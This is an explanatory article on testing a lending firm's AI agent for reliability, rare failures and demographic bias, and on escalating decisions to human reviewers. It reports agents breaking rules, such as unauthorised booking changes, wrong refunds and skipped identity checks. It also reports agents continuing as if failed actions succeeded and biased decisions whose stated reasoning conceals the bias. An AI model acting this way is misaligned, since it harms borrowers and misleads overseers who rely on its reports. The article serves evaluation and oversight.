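An agent that fails a task in all five runs also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little without a measure of accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, mostly failed the same tasks every time. It completed only 20.5% of the corrected airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

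Five runs are enough to expose an agent that often changes its answer, but they give only a rough score. An agent that succeeds or fails at random with even odds will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and it will produce five identical results on one task in sixteen. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 77% chance of not appearing in five runs.

Older consistency figures also need care because an early version of the formula gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. Four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Princeton has corrected the formula. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, their blog post about the study, but that range predates the correction.

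Many other studies report whether an agent succeeded in at least one of k runs, or in all k. If the runs are independent:

success at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success every time = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, and a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure matters to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works. A lender should look at the second, because each borrower gets one decision and nobody compares it with other runs.

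Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5% of runs, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the other 52.5% of tasks, where it succeeded in about 36% of runs.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller Chinese model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It completed 10.9% of the tasks every time and failed 10.7% every time, while results on the other 78% varied from run to run. Opus 5's average success rate was 15 points higher, but a deployer could count on it to complete more than four times as many tasks.

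Estimates of the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts are unstable when k is close to the number of trials run. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The usual method estimates its chance of eight successes in a row by counting how many of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contain no failure. Only one does, which gives an estimate of 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

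A pass or fail verdict can also hide differences in what the agent did. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small models do 50 clinical tasks five times each, at two temperatures. At the higher temperature, Llama-3.1-8B placed a medical order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28, the differences included a code, a recorded value or a dose. Yet the benchmark failed every run in 22 of the 43 tasks. The researchers don't claim that these rates apply to other models, but comparing actions across repeated runs is useful for testing any agent that changes records.

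The lender would compare the new payment dates, fees and letters as well as the decision to grant or refuse. Staff would have to separate differences that matter, such as a changed due date, from harmless ones, such as a changed timestamp. Bellibatlu and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of pairs of runs that differ. The share of tasks with any difference between runs can only rise as testers add runs, so it isn't comparable between a test with five runs and one with twenty.

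Repeated runs cost money, but the lender doesn't have to run every case the same number of times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which cases to run again, using a few initial runs and similarities between prompts. The lender might run every case five times and then give another twenty runs to cases that passed but closely resemble one that failed.

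### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also changed the format of the data, for example by turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM or renaming the fields in a database, and made some tools fail. They score each kind of robustness as a ratio, capped at 1:

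robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

If the lender's agent gets 85% of the unusual requests right in their original wording and 68% right after rewording, it scores 0.8. This ratio doesn't show changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten requests it had passed before and pass ten it had failed, it still scores 1, so the lender should also count how many individual decisions change.

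Someone has to check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. One of the study's sample rewordings changes a traveller's three checked bags to "a few bags with me", which could mean hand luggage. That sample came from a stronger rewording setting than the study used in its main tests. If a rewording changes "I would like to defer" to "I can't pay", the lender's policy may well require a different decision.

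The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and most models scored close to 1. But the test seems milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). Most of the faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and server errors. Only a tenth were incomplete, malformed or empty results, which an agent can mistake for real information.

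Tools caused far more trouble in the business tasks. Li and colleagues attributed an average of 80% of failed runs to tool use, including cases where the agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, or carried on as if an action had worked. So the lender should test empty and partial results at least as thoroughly as crashes. If a search for earlier deferrals returns nothing because a database is down, the agent may conclude that the borrower has had none.

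The test copy should also reject whatever the real system would reject. The clinical benchmark reported success to agents whenever the software could read their order, even if the real record server would have rejected it. An agent tested this way has no chance to notice and correct its mistake.

### Recording the agent's confidence

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that its work was correct. To measure calibration, they sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

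calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total number of tasks. Failure recognition is calculated from the same confidence ratings. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Random ratings would score about 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate successes from failures would score 1.

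An agent can do well on calibration and badly on failure recognition. Suppose the lender's agent reports 85% confidence on each of the 300 unusual requests and gets 85% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but the 45 wrong decisions have the same rating as the 255 right ones, so staff can't use the ratings to choose which decisions to check. On the corrected airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 for calibration and only 0.57 for failure recognition, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

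The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). It rewards calibration and failure recognition, but it also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always reports 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time scores 0.87, while one that always reports 50% and is right half the time scores 0.75. Neither agent's confidence helps identify which decisions are wrong. A deployer that wants to use confidence to decide which cases to send to staff should therefore look at failure recognition separately.

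### Grading failures by severity

Some failures are more serious than others. A lender can tolerate far more letters that misspell a borrower's name than letters that go to the wrong borrower. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount, and to grade each violation as low, medium or high severity. They weighted these grades 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. A task with several violations receives the weight of the most severe one.

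safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

GPT-5.2 had a safety score of 0.97 on the airline tasks, although it broke a rule in about 5% of them, with an average severity of about 0.63. A deployer that saw only the score might not guess that one task in twenty involved a fairly serious violation. Setting a separate limit for the worst outcomes is safer, such as requiring that no test run disclose one borrower's details to another.

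The grading should include violations that happened to do no harm. If an agent skips an identity check, it may do no harm when the caller is the real account holder, but the same shortcut would let in an impostor. An AI judge also makes mistakes, so a person should check at least the violations it grades as severe and a sample of the runs it passes.

### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between March 2024 and May 2026:

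| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning, GPT-5.2, o1, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4, 3.5 Haiku and 3 Haiku |

Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 corrected airline tasks, five times each, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

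Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where an agent has to navigate the web on its own. Calibration improved clearly, especially in the Claude models. Agents generally got better at recognizing their failures on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

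Rewording did little harm to most leading models on the airline tasks, but several models did much worse on GAIA. The researchers think the airline tasks limit the damage because only a few sequences of actions are valid. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search. By the same reasoning, the lender's agent might be safer with a simple deferral form than with a long letter that raises several problems.

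Larger models were often less consistent between runs than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents of all sizes tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The varying order is harmless for many tasks, but it makes an agent's records harder to audit. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

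The researchers acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. They also note that an AI judged safety, that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be in use. But they chose the measures before running the experiments, which reduces the risk that they picked ones to fit the conclusion.

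On 25 November 2026, Princeton's tracker still showed the same fifteen models, so it has no results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability can't be left to take care of itself as models become more capable. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but say that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that people keep giving them harder ones. Until agents reach that accuracy, it still matters whether anyone can tell where they will fail. In their blog post, they estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

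The reply is right about the lender's agent, which gets 15% of unusual requests wrong. But some newer evidence suggests that greater capability can improve consistency more than their results imply. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each on tasks to find the root cause of a fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

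Consistency of that kind doesn't help with tasks a model can't do. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents didn't get all three attempts right on any task in one group. More capable agents are probably steadier on work well within their reach, as Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions, but unreliable or consistently wrong beyond that. A deployer can only find out where its own cases fall by testing the agent on them, and it should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

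### What a clean test shows about rare failures

Some failures are so serious that the lender wants to know they almost never happen. Suppose it tests for one of these, the agent cancelling the wrong person's loan, and sees none. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

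(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the lender needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the lender needs about 4,750 trials in total, with no other failures.

The lender gets 300 unusual requests a month. A month without a wrongly cancelled loan is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, or three a month. The lender would need ten such months to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, a year's 3,600 unusual requests would produce 3.6 failures on average, with a 97% chance of at least one.

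Such estimates depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by expected use, but under three definitions of failure, ranging from harmful answers alone to a broad definition that includes gibberish. The lender should settle on a definition before testing, or it may be tempted to reclassify the one failure it finds.

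The trials also have to be independent and resemble real requests. If a lender runs 100 cases 30 times each, it gets 3,000 runs but learns little about requests unlike those 100. Suppose the agent always cancels the wrong loan when two borrowers share an address and a surname, and that one unusual request in 1,000 involves such a pair. A random sample of 3,000 different unusual requests has a 95% chance of including at least one such case, compared with about 10% for a random sample of 100, however many times the lender repeats each request.

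### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Running thousands of trials is often impractical, and direct testing loses precision as events become rarer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this applies even to OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which estimate how often a model will misbehave under realistic prompts. Some researchers therefore try to extrapolate from smaller tests.

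In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a request can have a small chance of causing a failure even if it hasn't caused one yet. They estimate this probability for each request in a test set, for example by running the request many times. They then rank the requests by risk, fit a line to how the risk rises across the top ten, and extend the line to a larger number of requests.

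The line is straight only when log(1/p) and n are both plotted on logarithmic scales, where p is the failure probability of the riskiest request among n. The method assumes that log(1/p) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 fails once in 1,000 runs, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 100 runs. In base 10, log(1/p) has dropped from 3 to 2, a factor of 2/3, so the next two values should be 4/3 and 8/9. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then fail about once in 22 runs, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 8.

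Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as whether a model would seek power. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all the settings in that experiment, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one, but not to promise a regulator a particular failure rate.

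Estimating small probabilities takes many runs. Testing 300 cases 100 times each would take the lender 30,000 runs, three times the agent's monthly workload. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by altering a model so that it misbehaves more often. They sample the altered model's answers and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

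This requires access to the model's weights, which a lender that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have. The researchers also tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length, so it isn't yet a method for agents.

Their results show why testing one wording of a request is not enough. They had another model paraphrase each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. Rewording may affect a loan decision much less, but a forecast based only on neatly worded requests could still be far too low.

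All these forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial. The riskiest test requests must also already show the pattern that holds for even riskier ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a forecast tends to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training agents so that their worst failures follow a more regular pattern, but that wouldn't supply the missing cases. If the lender's test set contains no borrowers who share a surname and an address, the lender can't use the other requests to predict how often the agent will mix such borrowers up. A loan officer who remembers a past mix-up could add the case in a few minutes.

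## Testing whether an agent's actions are biased

An agent can do well in reliability tests and still be biased. Suppose the lender's agent refuses borrowers with foreign-sounding names slightly more often than others, and does so on every run. It will score well for consistency, and the extra refusals may barely lower its accuracy. To detect this bias, the lender has to give the agent the same request under different names and compare what it does.

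### Even-handed words and uneven decisions

Asking a model about the groups, or reading what it writes about them, is easier than testing its actions but is not a reliable check for bias. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, asked models which group was most likely to do something, such as leave home before a flood. They then had the same models make the decision while playing characters from each group. GPT-4o showed a significant difference between groups in 1 of 12 cases when asked directly and in 11 of 12 when acting. In one scenario, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed advice not to join a protest, but none of the Black or Native American characters followed it.

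However, these agents were playing members of a group rather than making decisions about them. The model also wrote each character based on the scenario, which makes stereotypes more likely. Without that step, GPT-4o's gender and race differences in the flood scenario disappeared. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's direct answers, but it doesn't show how a lender's own agent treats borrowers.

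*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that older GPT models said gender should not influence immigration decisions, yet slightly favoured women when choosing between applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its hiring decision when only the details indicating race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

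The follow-up experiment by Keita and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter estimated $911 to $1,208 more for the man. The same change had almost no detectable effect on how warm or assertive the models made the candidate sound. Someone reading these explanations one at a time would find nothing wrong and might even come to share the model's preference.

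### The matched-profile test

A matched-profile test gives the agent cases that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications under different names.

The lender would start from real unusual requests, remove the borrowers' details and keep everything else fixed, including the amounts, dates, account history and wording of the message. The case shouldn't hint at a group. Alexander and colleagues checked this by having two researchers guess from each scenario's text whether it was meant to test race, gender or politics. They re-examined 40 scenarios and dropped 26.

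Staff then make a version of each request for every group. They should use several names per group, because a single name may be unusual in some other way. Each version goes to the agent in a separate run, so the agent can't see the other versions. If the agent ranks people or chooses between them, staff run every comparison in both orders, since the models in Bhargava and colleagues' hiring scenarios strongly favoured whoever came first. They also repeat every run, because two versions can get different decisions by chance.

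A test that records only the final decision can miss bias. The agent may grant two borrowers deferrals but charge one of them a fee or ask her for more documents. Scores can also show differences that a yes-or-no decision hides, such as when both versions of a case pass but one passes narrowly.

For yes-or-no decisions, the gap between two groups depends only on the pairs in which the versions got different decisions. Gao and colleagues analysed these with McNemar's test. If b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's version succeeded, and c is the number in which only the second group's did, then:

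χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

An agent with no preference would produce a value above 3.84 less than about 5% of the time. Suppose the lender tests 150 pairs and 12 get different decisions, 9 favouring the English name and 3 favouring the foreign one. The result is 25/12, or about 2.1, so the difference could easily be chance. The same proportions in 450 pairs, 27 against 9, would give 8.0, which is unlikely to be chance. For GPT-3.5, 953 decisions favoured White names and 443 favoured Black names, which gives about 186.

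### AgentFairBench

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to hiring, lending and emergency medicine in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote 48 short profiles of invented candidates, loan applicants and patients, and paired each with six names typical of White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The models decided whether to advance the candidate, approve the loan or escalate the patient. They also scored each candidate from 0 to 100 and chose a level from 1 to 5 for each loan's interest rate and each patient's urgency.

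The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also varied the instructions, telling a model to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it wanted one more piece of information. Another instruction was as long as the reasoning one but didn't ask for reasoning, to check whether length alone made a difference. The published results cover 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, and include Sonnet and Fable only for the hiring task.

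Haiku gave the same score on only 35% of repeated requests, compared with 97% for Llama, which ran at temperature zero. Without repeated runs, much of Haiku's variation could have looked like an effect of the names.

### Six groups against two runs

In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across the six names with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial bias. They later worked out that the expected ratio without any bias is about 2.25.

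Suppose the lender's agent rates each request out of 100, and two runs of the same request differ by 4 points on average. Six runs of that request, all under the same name, would typically span about 9 points from lowest to highest, because an extra run can widen the range but never narrow it. If six versions with different names also span 9 points, there is no sign that the names made a difference. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the average range is 1.128σ for two runs and 2.534σ for six:

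2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose an agent ignores names but refuses requests at random 10% of the time. Two runs of the same request will disagree 18% of the time, and six runs will include both decisions 47% of the time. An auditor who tried each request with six different names could therefore wrongly report that changing the name changed the decision in 47% of cases.

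The remedy is to compare the spread in scores across six names with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. After this correction, the median ratio was 0.88 across the 23 conditions with enough variation between runs to give a stable figure, so the names spread the scores no more than chance would. In two Llama conditions the spread was clearly above the noise, but no group scored consistently higher or lower in them.

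### A small effect in hiring

A bias too small to widen the spread can still recur across profiles. To look for such a bias, the researchers shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels produced differences between the groups' average scores as large as the real ones. They ran 34 of these tests, and one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

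Four conditions remained significant, all in hiring: Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable simulating a debate. In all four, candidates with White men's names scored lowest on average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Differences between the groups were about a sixth to a third as large as the random variation between runs, measured by their standard deviations.

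The test shows that the labels matter, but not which group really scores lowest. Five names per group are too few to separate a group's effect from that of particular names. White men's names also came last on twelve profiles that the researchers added later. But in one Haiku condition that narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest, 4.5 points behind the top group, the largest gap between groups in the study.

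The same data allow a check that US employment regulators use, the four-fifths rule. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. One of the 34 conditions fell below this level. Sonnet, deciding directly, advanced 50.0% of the candidates with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names:

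0.500 / 0.646 ≈ 0.774

With 24 profiles and two runs each, those rates correspond to 24 and 31 decisions out of 48. One more decision to advance a White man would have raised the ratio to 0.81, enough to pass. Because the rule doesn't account for sample size, a small test can fail by chance. The rule can also miss a real bias in a large test. For example, selection rates of 60% and 50% give a passing ratio of 0.83, even if thousands of cases confirm the 10-point gap.

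The study has further limits as evidence about agents. Each decision, even in the simulated debate, was a single model call. No tool ran, so a model that asked for more information got none and had to decide anyway. The profiles were synthetic and only 40 to 75 words long. The underwriter who reviewed the loan profiles gave them an average of 2.92 out of 5 for containing enough information to decide.

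People infer class as well as race from names. Ten volunteers who rated the names without seeing any profiles judged Black names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and White names in none. They took Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people 95% of the time. Anyone trying to find out why an agent refused a borrower needs to know whether it was because of her apparent race or her apparent class, though the difference matters little to the borrower.

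A lender can avoid several of these limits by applying the same design to its own agent and running the agent's tools in a test copy of the lender's systems. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A full set of 1,080 calls to Haiku cost about $2.20, though complete agent runs would cost more.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits have found larger effects, and some have found effects in the opposite direction. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real mortgage applications to test four small open models. Three of them refused applications from minority neighbourhoods more often than financially identical ones from White neighbourhoods, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The reasons the models gave for refusal also matched real lenders' decisions poorly, and the match was often slightly worse for applications from minority neighbourhoods.

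Studies also disagree on which gender models favour. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements, and most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. By contrast, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. The 2026 paper suggests the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the advertisement.

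These studies used different models, cues and tasks. The cues included neighbourhoods and names, and the tasks included choosing between a man and a woman and judging one person alone. There is therefore no reason to expect the studies to produce a single figure for the bias of language models.

A model can behave differently when the prompt becomes more realistic. Karvonen and Marks began with plain résumé-screening tasks and instructions to avoid bias, and found gaps in interview rates close to zero. Keeping those instructions, they then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open French model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

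Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part because Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone.) Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Even when résumés had no names, models responded to an alumni group that revealed the candidate had attended a historically Black university.

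The researchers found a remedy that still worked in these settings. They located the patterns in a model's internal calculations that distinguish race and gender, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but a lender that rents its model can't do it.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. Still, this finding is a reason for caution about the clean result that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4-mini. Their prompt named the firm but did not describe its culture or limit how many candidates the model could accept, and the model had to answer in one word without reasoning. Employers who use a longer prompt should test the model with that full prompt.

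### Bias confined to unusual cases

An agent can seem fair on average but have a bias that appears only when the facts don't settle the decision. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven models assign priorities to emergency calls that were identical except for a description of the suspect. All 34 of the largest differences in priority came from calls with ambiguous signs of a threat, rather than calls about violence in progress, where the facts left little room for the description to matter. On average, signs of religion, such as dress, had 2.4 times as much effect as race.

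Morla and colleagues made borderline profiles the largest category in their benchmark, and the hiring results support that choice. Haiku advanced 99.3% of the strong candidates and 0.2% of the weak ones, so a name could hardly have changed those decisions. It advanced 50.7% of the borderline candidates, which left more room for a name to affect the decision.

Suppose the lender's agent refuses one group 10 percentage points more often than another on unusual requests, but refuses both at the same rate on ordinary ones. If unusual requests make up 3% of each group's total, the overall gap is only 0.3 points. The lender therefore has to test unusual requests separately, using enough of them to detect the gap.

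### How many cases a subgroup test needs

One way to look for bias is to compare error rates in the decisions the agent has already made. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, two equally large groups each need roughly this many requests:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the agent gets 15% of one group's unusual requests wrong and 25% of another's, the lender needs about 250 unusual requests from each group to detect the difference. If the error rates are 15% and 20%, it needs about 900 from each. A group that sends three unusual requests a month would take nearly seven years to supply 250. Comparing it with a much larger group reduces the number needed from the smaller one, but collecting them would still take three or four years.

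Hospitals have the same difficulty. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, calculated a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap on its fairness measure with 8,000 patients per group, and an 88% chance with 12,000. The median subgroup in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest subgroup, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

Testing with matched profiles takes fewer cases, because both versions share the same facts. The lender also doesn't have to wait for cases, since staff can write them. Suppose the agent reaches different decisions on the two profiles in 20% of pairs, disfavouring one group in 15% and favouring it in 5%. About 155 pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. The lender would need fewer pairs if random variation caused fewer disagreements.

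Scores can reveal smaller effects than decisions can. Morla and colleagues found in simulations that using 36 profiles with three runs per name, or 50 profiles with two, gave a 97% chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores half as large as the standard deviation between runs. They prefer the first design, which takes 648 runs with six names, because the third run also gives a better estimate of the noise.

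The lender should settle these numbers before it starts testing, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until a difference becomes significant will eventually find one even if the agent is unbiased. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the numbers when the groups differ in size.

For very small groups, outcomes alone may never be enough to show whether an agent is biased. If an agent refuses 30% of all requests and a group has sent only two, it will refuse both 9% of the time by chance. Even this result, the worst possible for the group, isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out how large a group must be before any result could count as evidence.

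*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in its data, and the test detected it in about 9% of trials when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group too small to test as unresolved and looking at how the system reaches its decisions instead. The lender could check which facts the agent looks up for these borrowers, and whether a policy rule, such as a minimum credit history, works against them.

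### What a null result permits one to conclude

A test that finds no bias can rule out only effects large enough for it to detect. Suppose the lender runs 150 matched pairs and 18 get different decisions, nine in each direction. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 percentage points either way. The lender can say that a 10-point gap is unlikely on cases like these, but not that the agent is fair to within a point or two.

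Planting a bias in the data can show what a test is able to detect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) did this with rankings of patients. Its test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, with an uncertainty range well above zero. When the planted disparity was only 0.10, the test measured 0.08, but the range ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not distinguish the disparity from zero. The lender could do the same by changing a few of the agent's decisions to disadvantage one group and checking whether the analysis detects the bias.

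The test must also use cases where an agent's decisions could plausibly differ between groups. Haiku approved 93.8% of the borderline loans in AgentFairBench, so the lack of a difference between groups there is weak evidence that it is unbiased. Llama approved only 56% of the same loans and also showed no consistent preference, which makes the lending result more convincing. With three runs of each of the twelve loan profiles, the test of Haiku's scores had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in one group, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5.

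Software bugs can hide bias or make it appear where there is none. An earlier version of the study reported a nearly significant difference between groups in requests for more information. The researchers then found that their program had kept only the last run for each profile and group. When they included all the runs, the evidence of a difference disappeared.

Finally, a null result applies only to the model, instructions and cues in the test. If the lender tests names and finds no bias, it still doesn't know how the agent responds to a postcode or to a letter in imperfect English.

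## Choosing which cases a person must decide

Testing lets the lender estimate how often its agent makes wrong decisions, but it doesn't stop a particular wrong decision from reaching a borrower. To catch one in time, a person has to review the request before the decision takes effect. If an officer needs six minutes per request, checking all 10,000 monthly requests would take 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time staff. The lender therefore needs an escalation rule to determine which cases the agent must hand to a person. It can choose cases based on the action involved, the agent's confidence, a separate detector, or whether the agent asks for help, or it can choose them at random.

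### Selecting by action

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's approval before continuing. Gates usually come before actions that are irreversible or costly, or that affect someone's rights. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor. The lender might require approval before its agent closes a loan or sends a borrower's details to another company.

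Such a rule doesn't depend on the agent's ability to identify cases it can't handle reliably. Ordinary software can enforce it, and the lender can estimate beforehand how many cases it will produce. It works well for rare actions but less well for refusals, which are common as well as important to borrowers. If the agent refused three requests in ten, requiring a person to review every refusal would send staff 3,000 cases a month, or 300 hours of work, and would still miss every deferral granted in error.

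Dollar amounts are also a poor guide to harm, since a $200 payment can matter more to one borrower than a $2,000 payment does to another. The same action can be harmless or serious depending on the context. A letter about a joint loan is routine unless the couple has separated and the agent sends it to the wrong address.

### Selecting by the agent's confidence

The agent can rate its confidence in each decision, and the lender can send staff the decisions that fall below a threshold. Good calibration alone doesn't make this work, as the agent that always reported 85% confidence showed. In the following invented example, agents A and B each decide the 300 unusual requests, and each gets 45 wrong:

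| Agent | Stated confidence | Requests | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 150 | 15 |
| A | 80% | 150 | 30 |
| B | 99% | 200 | 2 |
| B | 57% | 100 | 43 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated. But suppose staff have time to check 100 requests and choose those with the lowest confidence. They would see 43 of the 45 errors with Agent B but only about 20 with Agent A, when a random 100 would be expected to include 15. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem with Agent A. At 85%, staff would check half the requests and 15 errors would go unchecked, while at 95% they would have to check every request.

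The two agents differ in failure recognition, which is about 0.60 for Agent A and 0.87 for Agent B if ties count as half. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than Agent A. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models for calibration, and that failure recognition is either harder to improve or not yet a priority.

An agent with poor calibration can still be useful if its ranking is good. If Agent B reported 99% and 95% instead of 99% and 57%, it would be badly overconfident, but the lender could send staff the requests rated 95%, which would still include 43 errors. The lender should therefore use test results to set its threshold rather than assume the percentages are accurate, and set it again whenever the model changes.

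The lender has to ask for the rating after the agent reaches a decision but before it changes the payment schedule.

Even a good threshold misses errors the agent makes with confidence. An agent that has misread a clause of the policy may be just as confident in those 45 refusals as in its correct decisions.

### Using a separate detector

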